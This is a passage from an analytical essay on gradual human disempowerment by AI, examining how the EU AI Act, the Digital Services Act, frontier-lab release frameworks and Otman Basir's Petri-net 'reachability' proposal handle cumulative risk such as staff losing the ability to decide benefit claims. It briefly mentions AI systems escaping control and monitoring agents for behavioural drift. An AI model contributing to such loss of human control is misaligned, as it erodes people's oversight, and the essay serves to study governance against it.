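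A supplier must also repeat its safety assessment if it changes a high-risk system in a way that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects whether the system complies. The first assessment is therefore a fixed baseline, but only for that product. If the ministry bought twelve compliant systems one after another, these rules would not require it to add up what its staff could no longer do.

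The Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring companies to assess the combined effect of their changes. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to elections, public debate, children and mental health. They must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks, and they must act on what they find. The assessment covers the design of the entire service, so a platform can't satisfy it by testing each change separately. But the Act sets no baseline year, so a company can compare each year's risks only with the previous year's and report little change, even if the small changes add up.

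In April 2024 the European Commission opened an early case under these duties over a single new feature, the rewards that the TikTok Lite app gave people for watching videos. TikTok had launched the app without assessing the risks first, and it withdrew the rewards from the EU that August. The Commission had also opened a case against TikTok's main service in February 2024. Two years later, when TikTok had been available in Europe for more than seven years, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and recommendations made the app addictive. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million for X in December 2025, was for misleading blue ticks and failures of transparency, not for systemic risk.

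### Releases judged by the risk they add

AI companies have their own rules for deciding whether a new model is safe to release. They often judge a model by how much risk it would add to what is already available. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, for instance, reserved its most serious category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. That category excluded models that help with something people can already do by other means.

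A good argument for this test is that if anyone can already download a model that explains how to attack a power station, withholding a second model with the same knowledge protects nobody and denies people its benefits. But problems arise when companies apply the test repeatedly, because each release adds to what is already available.

Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each new model may be up to 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already on the market. In the table, the first of these models has a danger score of 100.

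| Release | Danger score | Increase over the model before | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 214 | 10% | 114% |
| 16 | 459 | 10% | 359% |
| 24 | 985 | 10% | 885% |

The rule approves all 24 releases, and the last model is almost ten times as dangerous as the one the companies started from. Each company can truthfully say that it added little to what its rival had already released. A single company could make the same argument by comparing each new model with its own earlier ones.

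OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 partly avoided this. To decide whether a model gave novices meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons, OpenAI compared it with the tools available in 2021, a fixed baseline that doesn't rise when a competitor releases something. But the framework also allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the situation had changed, say so publicly and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 contained a similar provision, on the ground that Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

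Those conditions are better than none, but the company that wants to release the model still makes the decision. If companies published both the risk each release adds beyond the latest available models and the total risk added since a fixed date, a regulator could see a rise like the one in the last column.

Even with a fixed date, these frameworks, which mostly concern weapons, hacking and AI systems that escape control, would not cover gradual disempowerment. OpenAI's framework covered only severe harms that were either immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow loss of influence is not immediate, and people could remedy it for most of the time it was happening.

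Public bodies have left the same gap. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), written for Australia's AI Safety Institute, sets out how organisations should govern AI agents that deal with one another. Reid and colleagues describe gradual human disempowerment much as Kulveit and colleagues do, but leave it out of scope because they cover failures that can be traced to particular interactions between agents. They expect that company risk assessments will barely capture harms such as the loss of the dignity of work, and that markets will do little to prevent them.

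The omission is reasonable in a guide to agents, but one of the guide's recommendations could usefully be applied to staff as well. Because the online environment keeps changing, Reid and colleagues advise organisations to check whether an agent's behaviour has drifted from the organisation's own baseline.

### Forbidding the end state

Otman Basir, an engineer at the University of Waterloo in Canada, has proposed rules that apply to totals from the start. Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, defines a measure of how far people still take part in an institution's decisions:

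share preserved = 1 − (decisions made by automation alone ÷ all decisions)

A decision counts as automation alone if nobody had a meaningful chance to review, override or contest it. In a hospital triage example, the share must stay at or above 0.8, and a fall below that triggers action such as restoring an earlier version of the system.

Because this limit applies to the total, an office couldn't get round it by taking sixty small steps, but it could do so by having staff review many minor decisions. If the system decides 1,000 claims alone and staff review 4,000 changes of address, the share is exactly 0.8. The limit also depends heavily on how an auditor interprets "meaningful". At step 11 in the benefits office, a caseworker still confirmed every second look, and a lenient auditor would have counted all of them as human review.

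In *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, Basir (2026) goes further and proposes that an institution list the end states it must never reach, rather than judge steps. One such state is where people have a right of appeal on paper but nobody can hear their appeals. The institution would then arrange its procedures so that no sequence of permitted steps could lead to any of these states.

Basir describes those sequences with Petri nets, which engineers use to model processes that run side by side. A net has places that hold tokens, and events that add or remove them. A simple net for the benefits office might have a token for each of the forty trained caseworkers and one for the training course. One event hands a caseworker's files to the AI and removes that caseworker's token. Another closes the course. A third trains a new caseworker, which is possible only while the course is open.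 The office can have 0 to 40 trained caseworkers and the course can be open or closed, so there are 82 possible states. The ministry wants to forbid the state with no trained caseworkers and a closed course.

On the day the course closes, nothing else changes and all the caseworkers are still there, but the net shows that their number can only fall from then on. An official who used the net would ask what a step makes possible later, as well as what it does now, and would have noticed the problem with step 9.

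The ministry could block the end state by forbidding any handover that would leave fewer than ten caseworkers. That rule would be enough if handovers were the only way to lose caseworkers, but they also retire, and no rule can stop them. Once the net includes retirement, the office must also keep the course open and begin training people well before it is down to ten. Basir's method can only restrict events that somebody has the power to prevent, so a good net must also include events that nobody can prevent.

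The paper presents two theorems to support the method, but they add little to it. Basir defines a system as responsible if it can't reach a forbidden state. The first theorem, that a system is responsible if and only if it always stays within the permitted states, just restates this definition.

According to the second theorem, if a forbidden state is reachable, neither better goals for the AI nor oversight after the event can guarantee that the system won't reach it. That is true if a guarantee means making the state impossible to reach. Basir also concludes that a system that runs for long enough will eventually reach the forbidden state, but this doesn't follow. If the chance of reaching it is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the yearly chance never becomes zero, but the total chance stays below 2%. Goals and oversight that keep reducing the risk may therefore be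 worth having, even without a guarantee.

Checking a large net can also be impossible in practice. Computer scientists proved in the 1980s that a program can always work out whether an ordinary Petri net can reach a given state. But Guttenberg, Czerwiński and Lasota (2025), in *Reachability and Related Problems in Vector Addition Systems with Nested Zero Tests*, explain that the problem is "Ackermann-complete", which means that the work needed in the worst case grows extremely fast as nets get larger. They describe such growth using a family of functions. One of the early functions gives 16 for an input of 3, 65,536 for 4, and a number with almost 20,000 digits for 5, and the Ackermann function eventually outgrows every function in the family. If a net can make unrestricted use of events that happen only when certain places are empty, no program can answer the question in every case.

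The model of the benefits office is easy to check because it has only 82 states. A model of a whole economy would be hard to check, but the first obstacle would be drawing the net. In Basir's own example of an agency that scores welfare claimants for risk, one place holds "institutional reliance" on the scores and another holds the capacity for review. Basir doesn't say how much reliance one token stands for, and has not tried the net on a real agency. A proof that the net never reaches a forbidden state would not apply to an office that the net describes wrongly.

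Someone also has to choose the forbidden states. In Basir's 2025 design, a governance board approves the limits. A council representing the people affected can report harm and explain what those people value, but it only advises the board. Claimants would have more protection if their representatives could block changes to the limits, especially when the ministry that saves money from automation appoints the board.

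The board can also redefine the forbidden states later, and it needs some power to do so because the first list will contain mistakes. But if the board lowered the minimum from ten caseworkers to nine, and then to eight, it would bring back the moving baseline, and every step would comply with the rules in force at the time. Basir forbids the AI system to redefine the limits as it learns but sets no comparable restriction on the board.

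The history of the 1978 regulations suggests that parliament should set the ministry's minimum in a statute. The Council on Environmental Quality could not keep those regulations once a president had revoked the order behind them. The next minister could quickly remove a minimum set in internal policy, but to change a statute, the minister would have to ask parliament for a vote and explain publicly why the ministry no longer needs ten people who can decide a claim.
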